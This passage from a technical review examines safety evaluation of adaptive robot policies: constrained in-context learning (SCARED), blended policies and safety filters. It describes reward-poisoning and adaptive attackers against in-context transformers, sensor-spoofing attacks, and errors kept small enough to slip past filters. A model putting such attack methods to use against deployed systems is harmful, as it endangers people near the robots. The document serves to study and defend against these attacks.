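If each plan sampled from the frozen policy has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of K independent samples is dangerous is 0.5% for five plans and 9.5% for 100. A ranker that ranks dangerous plans highest can make them almost K times as common at each decision, while a good ranker makes them rarer. This limit holds however bad the ranker is, but not if the system refines plans with gradient steps or adds motions the policy didn't propose.

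Hossain and colleagues prove that when the list of actions is finite, the product of the frozen policy and the prior never selects an action to which the frozen policy gives zero probability. This guarantee excludes no commands in their robot experiments, because the frozen policy's probabilities there follow a bell curve, which gives every command some probability. Blending can also produce an action that neither model would choose. If the frozen policy steers left around a post and the prior steers right with equal confidence, the product at α = 0.5 steers straight at the post.

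A general limit on risk does exist, but it is too weak to help. Let δ be the largest difference, in any state, between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. Over T decisions,

probability of harm (new) ≤ probability of harm (frozen) + Tδ

To keep the added risk below 1% over 1,000 commands, δ must be at most 0.00001. For a bell curve with variance 0.04, that allows the mean to shift by about 0.000005. The blend in the worked example shifted it by 0.12. If the robot always executes the mean, any shift makes δ equal to 1. Hossain and colleagues derive a similar limit on lost reward. At a standard discount of 0.99, their limit multiplies the difference between the policies by 19,800, and they say it can't predict performance.

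Such limits assume the worst case. Many small changes are harmless, but Hossain and colleagues' check of the KL identity shows that some aren't. In the four original sets of recordings, the two rules' commands differed by at most two millionths, purely through rounding. In the harder tests, the average scores of matching rules still differed by up to 696 points, on the walker. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors growing over many steps. For example, a foot that lands slightly early changes the next stride, which can eventually lead to a fall.

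Plans can also differ greatly and still lead to the same outcome. Yuan and colleagues found that sets of plans chosen to be further apart were no more likely to contain a successful one. Distance between actions is therefore a poor measure of risk, because it can understate or overstate it.

It may be better to compare where the actions lead. Wang, Verghese and Schneider (2026), in *Latent Policy Steering*, train a value function that prefers plans whose predicted states resemble those in human demonstrations. The resemblance s runs from −1 to 1, and the training reward includes the term

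(s − 1)/2

The penalty ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 point for a complete mismatch. On a real robot arm, ranking with this value function improved the average performance of one policy by 62% and of another, π0.5, by 14%, relative to their starting levels. The method keeps the robot near familiar situations only to the extent that the world model predicts them correctly. A later section returns to errors in world models used as safety checks.

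### Testing the combination

If the prior, α and the list of permitted goals are fixed, the blend is a fixed policy, and reviewers can test it like any other. The approval has to name all three, and for a ranker also the world model, the scoring rule and the number of plans. A new goal that an operator enters on site creates unreviewed behaviour, as a new reward does for BFM-Zero.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful way to test a system that corrects a frozen policy. The policy acts alone until a monitor flags that it has stopped making progress. A planner then searches a world model for a short correction, starting from the policy's own plan, and returns control to the policy afterwards. The researchers ran 3,000 simulated episodes twice, once with the monitor and planner and once without, using the same starting positions and random numbers. Both runs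 of an episode are identical until the monitor triggers a correction, so any difference in outcome comes from the intervention.

Success rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The system succeeded in 369 episodes that would otherwise have failed, but failed in 102 that would otherwise have succeeded. In some of those 102, the world model wrongly predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle, and the robot knocked it over. Crosby and colleagues warn that the planner can exploit errors of this kind. On a real arm opening a lunchbox, success rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials).

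For safety, the 102 spoiled episodes matter more than the net gain, because the approved policy would have handled them correctly. A count of successes also doesn't show how serious each new failure was. A reviewer could ask for the same paired runs for any blend or ranker, with injuries, collisions and falls counted separately.

It is less clear who would do this. Crosby and colleagues' system does not need access to the frozen policy's weights. They present this as an advantage because suppliers increasingly keep weights closed or offer policies only as an online service. An operator could therefore add such a system without the supplier's help. The operator would then be unable to inspect the policy, and the supplier would not know what had been added to it.

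Hossain and colleagues suggest warning signs an operator could look for without running the new combination on a robot. One is a frozen policy that already scores close to the maximum, and another is a large disagreement between the policy and the prior on recorded states. They have not tested whether these signs predict failure. Measuring the disagreement also requires the policy's action probabilities, which the operator won't have if the supplier returns only commands.

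## SCARED: keeping a policy within a cost limit while it learns from context

In LocoFormer's training, later reward can make up for an early fall, but it can't undo an injury to someone the robot falls on. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) introduced SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual), which counts harm separately from reward and trains a policy to keep harm below a limit in every attempt. The weights stay fixed in use, and an operator can change the limit by entering one number.

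### Why the limit has to cover the learning phase

A policy that doesn't adapt carries out a task it has already practised, so developers can measure before release how often it causes harm. But a policy that learns from its context is still exploring when people are around it. If a robot hit ten obstacles on its first attempt in a new building and none on its next nine attempts, a test of its final behaviour would miss all ten collisions.

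Meeting a limit in training is also weak evidence that a policy will meet it in a new setting. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that stayed within their safety limits during training frequently broke them on new patients.

### A reward, a cost and a budget

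SCARED treats each task as a constrained Markov decision process. After every action, the policy receives a reward for progress and a cost for harm. A user sets a budget δ, the most cost that one attempt, or episode, may accumulate. If Gₖ is the total reward in episode k and Dₖ its total cost, the aim over K episodes is to

maximize E[G₁ + … + G_K] subject to E[Dₖ] ≤ δ for every k

One test task, SafeDarkRoom, is a 9 by 9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles. The agent observes only its own position. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, and each step onto an obstacle adds 1 to the episode's cost. With a cost limit of 5, the agent may step on obstacles up to five times per episode on average.

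The limit applies to each episode separately. If the expected costs of three episodes are 9, 4 and 2, their average is 5, but the first exceeds a budget of 5. A follow-up from the same group, *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), requires only the average over all episodes to stay within the budget, so it would allow these three episodes.

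### Copying another algorithm's learning history

A policy can acquire the ability to learn from context by imitating an algorithm that learns. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind introduced this technique in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and save its whole history on each, from the first clumsy episodes to the competent last ones. A transformer then learns to predict each action from the history before it, by minimizing

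L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

Here n indexes the tasks, and hₜ₋₁ is the history up to the previous step. The actions improve along each history, so the transformer can predict them well only if it captures how the algorithm improves. Its context must therefore span several episodes. Once trained, the transformer improves on new tasks with fixed weights, and it needs less experience than the algorithm it copied.

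Moeini and colleagues use a safe version of this method as a baseline. It copies PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that penalizes cost while it learns, and the history includes the cost of every step. The policy also receives targets for how much reward it should still earn in the episode and how much cost it may still incur. During training, the targets come from the completed episodes. In use, an operator sets both and may ask for an impossible combination, such as high reward with zero cost.

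### How SCARED trains the policy

SCARED trains a policy by trial and error instead of by copying another algorithm. The training program repeatedly draws a random task and a random budget, then runs the policy for 50 episodes in the grid or 20 in the robot tasks. The policy keeps its memory from one episode to the next.

The policy has one extra input, the remaining budget. This starts at δ in each episode and falls with every cost, so a budget of 5 drops to 2 after three obstacles. The policy trains with many budgets, so it can learn to take more risks when more budget remains. However, nothing in SCARED stops the agent when the remaining budget reaches zero.

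Training enforces the budget through a penalty:

L(π, λ) = E[G₁ + … + G_K] − λ Σₖ [gₖ]₊, where gₖ = E[Dₖ] − δ

The brackets [x]₊ mean x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the multiplier λ is the price of each unit of cost over budget. After each improvement to the policy, the multiplier changes according to the worst episode:

λ ← [λ + η maxₖ gₖ]₊

With expected costs of 9, 4 and 2 and a budget of 5, the values of gₖ are 4, −1 and −3. They sum to zero, so if the penalty used the plain sum, a policy could offset a dangerous first episode with two cautious ones. The brackets remove the negative values and leave a penalty of 4λ. The multiplier rises by 4η and keeps rising as long as the worst episode is over budget.

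Moeini and colleagues avoid the standard approach of giving each episode its own multiplier because it fixes the number of episodes in advance. Multipliers for late episodes may also get fewer updates, which makes training unstable.

The printed pseudocode, unlike the equation, restarts the running maximum at every episode, so the multiplier would depend on the last episode in a series rather than the worst. This is probably a mistake in the text, but a reviewer should check the released code, because the last episode tends to be among the least costly.

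### What the theorem proves

A policy and a multiplier form a fixed point if the policy maximizes L for that multiplier and the update leaves the multiplier unchanged. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policy at any fixed point meets the budget in expectation in every episode, and that no other policy within the budget earns more reward.

If the worst episode were over budget, the multiplier would rise, so no episode is over budget at a fixed point. The penalty is then zero, and a policy that maximizes L earns at least as much as any other policy within the budget. Conversely, every optimal policy within the budget belongs to a fixed point if the multiplier is large enough.

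The proof assumes that expected reward and cost are bounded and change continuously with the policy, and that some optimal policy meets the budget. The second direction also assumes a zero duality gap, meaning that with suitable multipliers, the penalized problem has the same optimum as the original.

Moeini and colleagues don't prove that training reaches a fixed point. Their update also requires the best possible policy for the current multiplier, but a real network improves in small gradient steps. And costs can be measured only on the training tasks, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a new building with obstacles in different places.

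### Test tasks unlike the training tasks

Earlier tests of in-context learning usually hid the goal in places that training had left out. A policy can often solve such tasks by interpolating between nearby goals it has practised. Moeini and colleagues therefore moved both goals and obstacles. If d is the distance from the centre, where the agent starts, a position's chance of holding an obstacle is proportional to

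e^(−αd) in training and e^(αd) in testing

At their setting of α = 0.5, a square four steps from the centre has about a seventh of the centre's weight in training and about seven times the centre's weight in testing. They prove that the two distributions stop overlapping as α grows without limit. At 0.5 the distributions still overlap, so the tests cover a large shift but not entirely unfamiliar layouts.

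Two simulated robots, Point and Car, face the same shift in continuous space. They sense their own position and motion but have no lidar, so they can't detect a goal or a hazard before reaching it. Two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, incur a cost when they exceed a hidden speed limit. The limits used in testing don't appear in training but come from the same range, which makes these tasks easier to generalize to.

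### Returns and costs

In all five tasks, SCARED's reward per episode rose and its cost fell as the context grew. Moeini and colleagues plot these results as curves. The Q-Barrier paper by Kwon and colleagues gives SCARED's average costs on the same kinds of task.

| Task | Budgets tested | Average budget | SCARED's average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1–15 | 8 | 1.66 |
| Point | 10–50 | 30 | 4.0 |
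| Car | 10–50 | 30 | 2.95 |
| HalfCheetah | 0–5 | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ant | 0–5 | 2.5 | 1.34 |

The figures for Point and Car leave out the first one or two episodes, when costs tend to be highest. In SafeDarkRoom, the agent earned 0.62 points per episode on average, out of a possible 1. In Car, its return reached 0.9 at around the seventh episode.

Moeini and colleagues also varied the budget. Total reward rose with the budget in every task, and the highest cost in any episode followed the budget closely, with nearly all episodes staying within it. But SCARED used small budgets poorly. With a budget near 1 in SafeDarkRoom, it earned fewer than 10 points over 50 episodes. Adding a filter that reweights risky actions, a form of the shielding covered in a later section, raised the total above 40 and kept the cost within the budget.

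### Methods that did not adapt safely

Safe algorithm distillation did fairly well in SafeDarkRoom but poorly elsewhere. In Ant, its cost rose and its return fell as the context grew. In Point and Car, its return improved but its cost did not fall. It also responded erratically to the cost budget. In SafeDarkRoom, its total reward tended to fall when the operator raised it.

SafeMeta, a gradient-based method that updates its weights on each new task, earned high returns in the two running tasks but did not reduce its violations. In HalfCheetah, its average cost was around 6 when the budget was 1. A second gradient-based method, MAML with a cost penalty, did not both perform well and stay safe in any task. Neither method's behaviour changed with the budget. Moeini and colleagues conclude that updating the weights is not enough without a record that spans episodes, although two methods are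 a small sample for such a general conclusion.

Later work suggests that algorithm distillation failed partly because of the histories it copied. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, by Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (November 2026), replaced PPO-Lagrangian with a hand-designed teacher. The teacher explores more when more budget remains, and switches to an expert controller once it has found the goal or the speed limit. A policy trained on the teacher's histories achieved a return of about 351 in Ant, where the earlier version's return was negative, and its success rate in Car rose from about 5% to 49%. The tasks and training settings also changed, so the teacher may not account for all of the improvement.

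The teacher exceeded its budget in 5% to 33% of episodes, depending on the task and the quality of its expert. Training by imitation alone does not reward a policy for staying within budget more often than its teacher.

### What an average cost hides

The same paper adds a correction called A-Lag, which makes costly actions less likely while the weights stay fixed:

new probability of a ∝ original probability of a × e^(−λĉ(a))

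Here ĉ(a) is the predicted immediate cost of action a. The multiplier λ now changes in use, after every episode:

λ ← λ + η(D − δ)/B

D is the cost of the episode just finished, B is the largest budget used in training, and λ must stay between zero and a preset maximum. In the grid task, η is 1 and B is 15, so an episode that costs 8 on a budget of 5 raises λ by 0.2. This makes an action with one more unit of predicted cost about 18% less likely relative to the others. An operator can log λ as a single number, but it rises only after an episode goes over budget.

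Kwon and colleagues measured each method's average cost, how often it exceeded its budget, and by how much. The last column below is their average excess over all episodes divided by the share of episodes over budget.

| Task and method | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average excess when over |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, safe distillation | 3.70 | 12.3% | 20 |
| HalfCheetah, with A-Lag | 3.59 | 15.8% | 13 |
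| Ant, safe distillation | 5.55 | 35.6% | 6 |
| Ant, with A-Lag | 4.08 | 18.4% | 12 |

The budgets averaged 7.5. Every average cost in the table is below that, yet between 12% and 36% of episodes went over their budgets. In HalfCheetah, the policy with A-Lag had the lower average cost but broke its budget more often. In Ant, it broke the budget about half as often but by twice as much, which could mean fewer but more serious injuries.

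These tests did not include SCARED, but its constraint leaves the same gap because it limits only the expected cost. A robot that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 50 in the tenth meets a limit of 5. Moeini and colleagues plot the highest episode cost, which is more informative than a mean, but they average it over test tasks, so low costs on other tasks can mask a severe violation on one.

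Other researchers use stricter safety measures. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) train a network to estimate the probability that the agent will avoid unsafe regions indefinitely. The estimate depends on both the agent's physical state and its current belief about the task, because an agent that has not located the hazards can't tell from its position alone whether a step is safe. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) provides a formal safety guarantee during use and includes experiments in grid navigation.

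### Runs longer than those in training

A policy that adapts safely at first can become unsafe later. In the Q-Barrier paper, Kwon and colleagues trained policies for Point and Car on contexts of about 20 episodes, then ran them for 100 episodes with frozen weights. The policies used SCARED's training objectives and the added filter.

In Point, the average cost rose from 1.7 in the 20th episode to 11.5 in the 100th, and the return fell from 0.64 to 0.34. In Car, the return fell from 0.91 in the 20th episode to 0.04 in the 50th. The policies never received a longer record than they had in training, because the oldest steps dropped out as new ones arrived.

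A SafeDarkRoom policy trained on contexts of about ten episodes got worse in a similar way. Its average cost rose from 1.1 in the 10th episode to 4.7 in the 50th, while a policy trained on contexts of about 50 episodes had a cost of 0.6 in the 50th. A reviewer who stopped testing at the training length would have approved all of these policies based on their best results. Tests should therefore run for at least as long as the robot will operate between memory resets.

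### Hazards found by hitting them

In SafeDarkRoom, Point and Car, a policy first learns of an obstacle by touching it and incurring a cost. Even an ideal policy would therefore incur some cost in its early episodes, and with a budget of zero it could only stand still or move and risk hitting something. Many real robots have cameras and would see most obstacles in time, but they might still discover a slippery floor or a fragile shelf only by touching it.

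Adding up costs also makes different harms interchangeable. If a light bump costs 1 and an injury costs 5, five bumps use as much of the budget as one injury. Someone has to choose those numbers before training, and an operator who doesn't know them has little idea how much harm the budget allows.

The budget also resets each episode, so 50 episodes with a budget of 5 allow an expected total cost of 250. A robot that works all day has no natural episodes, so its developer has to decide whether the budget covers a minute or a shift, and whether restarting the robot resets it.

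These experiments all ran in simulation, where the program records every cost. A real robot needs a sensor for each kind of harm it must limit. If the sensor misses a collision, the remaining budget stays too high and the context has no record of the hazard, so the robot may well hit it again. An attacker could cause the same error by suppressing the signal, much like the reward corruption described in the next section.

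Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a cost signal and a suitable budget, and that it does not remove the risk from hazards nobody modelled. They recommend human oversight and additional safety mechanisms.

### Who may raise the budget

An operator could set a low budget when people are nearby and a higher one in an empty warehouse, without retraining the policy. The operator can also raise the risk without any review, since changing the budget from 1 to 10 changes neither the weights nor the software version. An operator who has to meet a production target has a reason to do this, because SCARED earns more reward with a larger budget.

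A budget is at least easier to review than a new reward for BFM-Zero, because it is one number with a known range. Reviewers could test the policy at several budgets, approve a maximum for each site, and require separate software to reject anything higher. The approval would also have to specify what counts as a cost, how long an episode lasts and when the memory resets. A budget above the training range, such as 40 for a policy trained on a grid task with budgets up to 15, is out of distribution, so the policy's response to it is unpredictable.

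An outside inspector with a log of budgets and costs could calculate how often the robot exceeded its limit and by how much, without access to the weights. If those costs come from the same sensor that the policy relies on, the log will omit the collisions that the sensor misses. The inspector would need a second source, such as the site's injury and damage reports.

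## Corrupting the rewards that a deployed policy learns from

Rewards shaped the weights of RMA's walking policy only during training. The deployed policy computes each action from the robot's state, its previous action and the latent, so falsifying a reward would not change how the robot walks.

A policy that learns from rewards in its context is vulnerable to false ones, because each reward is an input to later actions for as long as it stays there. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) measured how much damage reward poisoning, the deliberate falsification of rewards, can do to such a policy, and trained one to withstand it. These attacks corrupt the context and leave the weights unchanged, whereas most earlier research on reward poisoning dealt with training, where the damage ends up in the weights.

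### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

The policy under attack is a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Its simplest test is a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options that each give a random reward around an unknown average.

The training program draws a random task, collects a record D of actions and rewards from it, picks a state s and looks up the best action a* for that state. The transformer learns to predict that action by minimizing

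L(θ) = −Σⱼ log P(a* | s, Dⱼ; θ)

where Dⱼ is the first j entries of the record. The choices in the record can be poor or random, because the label, unlike in algorithm distillation, is always the best action.

During deployment, the record starts empty and grows with every action and reward, while the weights stay fixed. The policy tries several options at first and settles on one as evidence accumulates. Lee and colleagues prove that under some conditions this amounts to posterior sampling, which draws one task from those that fit the record and takes the best action for that task. A false reward in the record therefore changes which tasks seem to fit.

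### Altered rewards within a budget

In the attack that Sasnauskas and colleagues study, an attacker alters each reward with probability ε before it reaches the policy. The attacker knows the true reward, but the policy receives only the final number, with no indication of whether it was altered. The attacker tries to minimize the true reward that the policy earns.

In the basic version, the attacker adds a fixed shift φ to the altered rewards of each option. An option with a true average of μ then appears to pay

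μ + εφ

Suppose the best option gives an average reward of 0.9 and the next best gives 0.6. If an attacker subtracts 1 from 40% of the best option's rewards, its observed average falls to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A policy that chooses the option with the highest observed average then switches to the second option and receives 0.3 less reward per step on average.

A budget B limits the combined size of the shifts, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The limit is soft: the attacker can exceed it but incurs a penalty. The main tests use five options with averages between 0 and 1, ε = 0.4 and B = 3. This makes the attacker powerful, because using the whole budget on one option could move that option's apparent average by 1.2, more than the entire range of true averages.

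### Training against a population of attackers

The defended policy, AT-DPT, begins as an ordinary DPT and is then trained further on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker. In every round, the policy acts for 500 steps while the attackers shift its rewards. Each attacker then adjusts its shifts to reduce the true reward further, and the policy trains to predict the best action from the corrupted record. In the bandit tests, this extra training runs for 20 rounds and takes about 25 minutes, compared with more than three hours for the original training.

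In the example above, the best option's rewards now fall into two groups, one around 0.9 and one around −0.1. A simple average mixes them, but a policy trained on many such records could learn to recognize the pattern and rely on the genuine group.

The next table gives regret, the reward lost over 500 steps compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would lose about 167. In the middle column, each method faces attackers trained against it. For AT-DPT, these attackers come from a separate training run.

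| Method | No attack | Trained attackers | Random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 10.2 | 92.5 | 33.9 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 | 38.1 |
| Robust UCB | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

The attack multiplied DPT's regret by five, and the extra training removed almost three quarters of the increase. Thompson sampling and UCB are standard bandit algorithms that balance trying uncertain options against using good ones. Their robust versions allow for some corruption. Robust UCB does this by discarding the highest and lowest rewards for each option. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned both robust versions because the recommended settings performed worse.

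AT-DPT still had an advantage because, unlike the classical algorithms, it had trained on the same kind of task and attack. Its lead was smaller when the attackers altered only 10% of rewards. In that setting, under attackers trained against AT-DPT, its regret was 14.1, compared with 18.9 for robust UCB. Without an attack, robust UCB had lower regret than AT-DPT, 9.2 compared with 11.8.

An attack can work without knowledge of the exact policy it targets. Attackers trained against Thompson sampling raised DPT's regret to 62.0, slightly higher than attackers trained against DPT itself did.

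The last column is more relevant to accidental faults, which probably resemble random shifts more than a planned attack. AT-DPT had the highest regret there, although the differences are small. Under attackers aimed at DPT, a policy trained only on random shifts had a regret of 40.3, compared with 24.1 for AT-DPT, which was trained against attackers. Training with random noise in a simulator, the usual preparation for robot policies, may therefore give limited protection against someone who chooses the errors deliberately.

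### Attackers that respond to the policy

The attackers described so far use the same shifts throughout a run. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, transformers that choose each false reward based on the policy's past actions.

| Policy | No attack | Fixed attackers | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| AT-DPT trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
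| AT-DPT trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against fixed attackers gave almost no protection from adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attackers protected against both kinds, but it raised regret by about three quarters when there was no attack. Sasnauskas and colleagues call the loss against fixed attackers "quite small", though regret was two thirds higher (38.0 versus 22.8). A developer therefore has to guess which kind of attacker the policy will meet, and the approval should name that kind.

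The defence worked best when the options' rewards were related. In one test, two hidden numbers determined the average rewards of all ten options. The attack raised DPT's regret from 3.4 to 71.4 and that of a robust classical algorithm from 2.9 to 35.4, but AT-DPT's regret stayed below 4. Sasnauskas and colleagues explain that AT-DPT has learned which combinations of rewards are plausible and can discount the rest. On an unfamiliar task, however, the policy might discount genuine rewards because they don't fit what it has learned.

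The AT-DPT paper does not prove that training settles on a policy that no permitted attacker can beat. Training also requires labels that identify the best action. Replacing 30% of these labels with the second-best action raised AT-DPT's regret under attack from 24.2 to 41.2.

### A grid and a simulated room

Darkroom2 is a 5 by 5 grid with two hidden goals, one worth 1 point per step and the other worth 2. Miniworld is a simulated room in which the agent receives small camera images and must find which of four boxes gives a reward. The figures are average rewards per episode.

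| Problem and policy | No attack | Attackers trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| Darkroom2, DPT | 306.8 | 143.5 |
| Darkroom2, AT-DPT | 267.4 | 242.2 |
| Miniworld, DPT | 110.0 | 70.2 |
| Miniworld, AT-DPT | 112.7 | 104.8 |

In one Darkroom2 run, the attacker raised the reward at the better goal from 2 to 3. DPT had never received a 3 in training, and it responded by staying at a square with a lower reward. An unfamiliar false reward can therefore do harm even when it makes a good choice look better. After another round of training, the change no longer affected the policy.

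The defence has a larger drawback in Darkroom2 than in the bandit tests. AT-DPT lowers the score by 39 points when there is no attack and raises it by 99 when there is one, so it improves the average score only if attackers interfere with more than about 29% of episodes. In the main bandit test, the threshold is 4%. Someone worried about rare but dangerous failures might still accept a lower average score.

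Natural policy gradient, a conventional algorithm, also lost little performance in Darkroom2, where its score fell from 241.7 to 228.9 under its own attackers. However, it updates its weights and needed 100 episodes of practice on each new task. The Miniworld results are less certain, with margins of error of 15 to 24 points.

### Rewards on a robot

Nobody has tested this attack or this defence on a physical robot. The closest step towards robots is *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a larger DPT trained on 209 tasks, including simulated walking, robot hands and robot arms. The model's context contains rewards, but the main experiments use only uncorrupted ones.

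Vintix II can add each new reward to its context as it acts, discarding the oldest entry when the context is full, so a false reward eventually disappears. Alternatively, an operator can fill the context with a fixed record of demonstrations, like the recordings that Yang, Finn and Sadigh give their robot arms, so no false reward can enter during the run.

A real robot's rewards come from a source such as a sensor, a person's ratings or a second model that estimates progress. Whoever controls that source can influence the robot without modifying the policy itself, so the source needs protection from tampering. The costs that SCARED's policy reads need the same protection.

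### False sensor readings in the record

RMA, LocoFormer and RoboAda don't use rewards while they run. They adapt to the robot's motion, so their equivalent weak point is the sensor readings. A false reading immediately affects any policy, but in an adaptive policy it also enters the runtime state and can influence actions after the sensor has recovered.

How long corrupted data stays in use depends on the design. It leaves RMA's record after half a second, but could have some influence in LocoFormer for about 30 seconds. RoboAda gives old labels steadily less weight. In the L1 cart example, a sudden error of 0.01 metres per second in the measured speed would look like a force of about 2 N for one 5-millisecond step. If the error then stayed constant, the predictor would adjust to it and the false force would vanish.

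A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how long a past input can affect its choices. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) added noise to a single past image in simple games and found that this could change the policy's choices much later. To rule out the image-processing layers as the cause, they also shuffled the first few observations without altering any of them, and the choices still changed. A transformer was affected too. Past observations influenced these policies even in games where the current image contained all the information they needed.

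No published study appears to have deliberately falsified the motion record of RMA, LocoFormer or RoboAda, so there is little direct evidence of how this attack would affect adaptive robots. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. They tested a four-legged robot whose policy has a recurrent memory and had already succeeded in an underground robotics competition. They trained an attacker to combine small errors in the robot's estimated tilt with awkward speed commands and pushes, and it destabilized the robot on flat ground. They used the pushes in simulation but not in their tests on the real robot.

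Shi and colleagues then tested a defence on a simpler policy. They retrained the policy against an attacker that could push from only one side, then trained a new attacker that could push from both. The new attacker made the robot fall, mostly by pushing from the side that the retraining had not covered.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* repeats this contest over several rounds on a simulated humanoid. The attacks in this 2026 study combine false sensor readings with interference in the robot's commands. All 16 episodes without an attack succeeded, including eight with the defence running. With no defence, 30 of the 40 episodes under attack failed. Defences fixed particular failures, but later attacks got around those defences, for example by keeping errors too small for a filter to reject.

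When both the attack and the defence were active, the robot reached its goal in 25 of 120 episodes. In 90 of these episodes, the attack had stopped the robot when it was undefended, and the defended robot succeeded in 11. In the other 30, the attack had not stopped the undefended robot, but the defended robot succeeded in only 14. The defence may therefore have caused some of the failures.

Natural sensor faults have received more attention. *CAP* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that uses a depth camera and a memory of the terrain. In simulation, heavy corruption of the depth images lowered its success rate only from 99.6% to 97.9%, while a version trained without corrupted images fell to 89.2%. A rival policy that had trained on corrupted images still dropped from 91.3% to 47.6%, so such training isn't always enough. *CAP* also warns that the memory can compensate for a short loss of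 vision but may drift from the real terrain during a long one.

*MotionVLA* (2026) corrupts only the motion history that a robot policy reads and leaves its current camera images clean. Average success fell by 0.5, 3.5 and 9.0 percentage points under mild, medium and severe corruption. The effect was modest, perhaps because the policy could still use the current images, whereas RMA's adaptation module has only the history.

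The type of error used in training also matters. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1 to perform a 43-second dance. This policy doesn't adapt, but it reads an estimate of the robot's position that drifts over time. After training with random jitter, the robot followed the drifting estimate and fell. After training with errors that drift, it relied less on the estimate and completed its first sustained run without a safety rope. The second version scored lower in simulation (35.4, down from 40.3), so choosing by those scores alone would have selected the policy that fell.

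An attacker may be able to interfere with a robot's sensors without access to its software. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of attacks, explains that sound can disturb the inertial sensors that humanoids and drones use for balance. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) notes that four-legged robots depend heavily on these sensors, along with joint and foot-contact readings, to estimate their position and speed. Cross-checking several kinds of sensor is a promising defence, but the survey notes that nobody has implemented it specifically for quadrupeds.

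Sasnauskas and colleagues leave false observations to future work, but their training method could suit an adapter like RMA's. The method requires the correct answer for every corrupted record, and RMA's simulator already provides the true latent. A developer could train attackers to alter the half-second record within a set limit while training the adapter to recover that latent. An independent team could then freeze the adapter and test it by training new attackers against it, including kinds the developer had not used.

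## Safety filters that rely on estimates made while the robot runs

Training an adapter against attackers makes its estimates harder to corrupt, but some will still be wrong. A safety filter checks the action that the whole system proposes, without changing the adapter, and automatically substitutes another if the action looks unsafe. But the filter has to predict what the action will do, and a change in the robot's physics can make that prediction wrong too.

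### How a filter decides

Suppose a robot arm is reaching past a vase. Engineers define a margin l(z), which is positive while the vase stands and negative once it has toppled. The filter's value function V then gives the smallest margin the arm will reach from state z if it acts as safely as possible from now on:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max V(z′) }

Here z′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the arm's possible actions. If the margin is now 0.6 and the best action leads to a state with value 0.2, V is 0.2. If every action leads to a state with a negative value, V is negative too, even though the vase is still upright.

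Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and compares its value with a threshold δ. If δ is 0.15, an action whose predicted next state has a value of 0.2 goes ahead. If the value is 0.1, a backup policy trained to keep the margin as large as possible takes over.

No simple equations describe how a vase topples, so developers often learn these parts from recordings. The world model compresses camera images into a latent and predicts the next latent. A classifier trained on labelled failures supplies the margin. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the value function and the backup policy on the world model's predictions. LatentSafe is a filter of this kind and a baseline in the experiments below.

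### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A value function trained on wrong predictions inherits their errors. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car. The world model was trained without recordings of the car entering one of two forbidden zones. When it predicted a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place outside it, so a filter trained on such predictions could rate the drive as safe.

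The safety filter UNISafe trains several extra networks to predict the next latent. Their predictions tend to differ more where recordings are scarce. UNISafe counts a large difference as a failure, just like a collision, so its backup policy also learns to return to familiar states.

In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting conditions.

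| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| LatentSafe | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
| UNISafe, cruder measure of disagreement | 54 | 18 | 28 | 50.9 |

UNISafe halved the failures, but the arm still failed in one run out of five. The cruder uncertainty measure, which mixes lack of knowledge with ordinary randomness, prevented two more failures per 100 runs but left 20 more runs unfinished.

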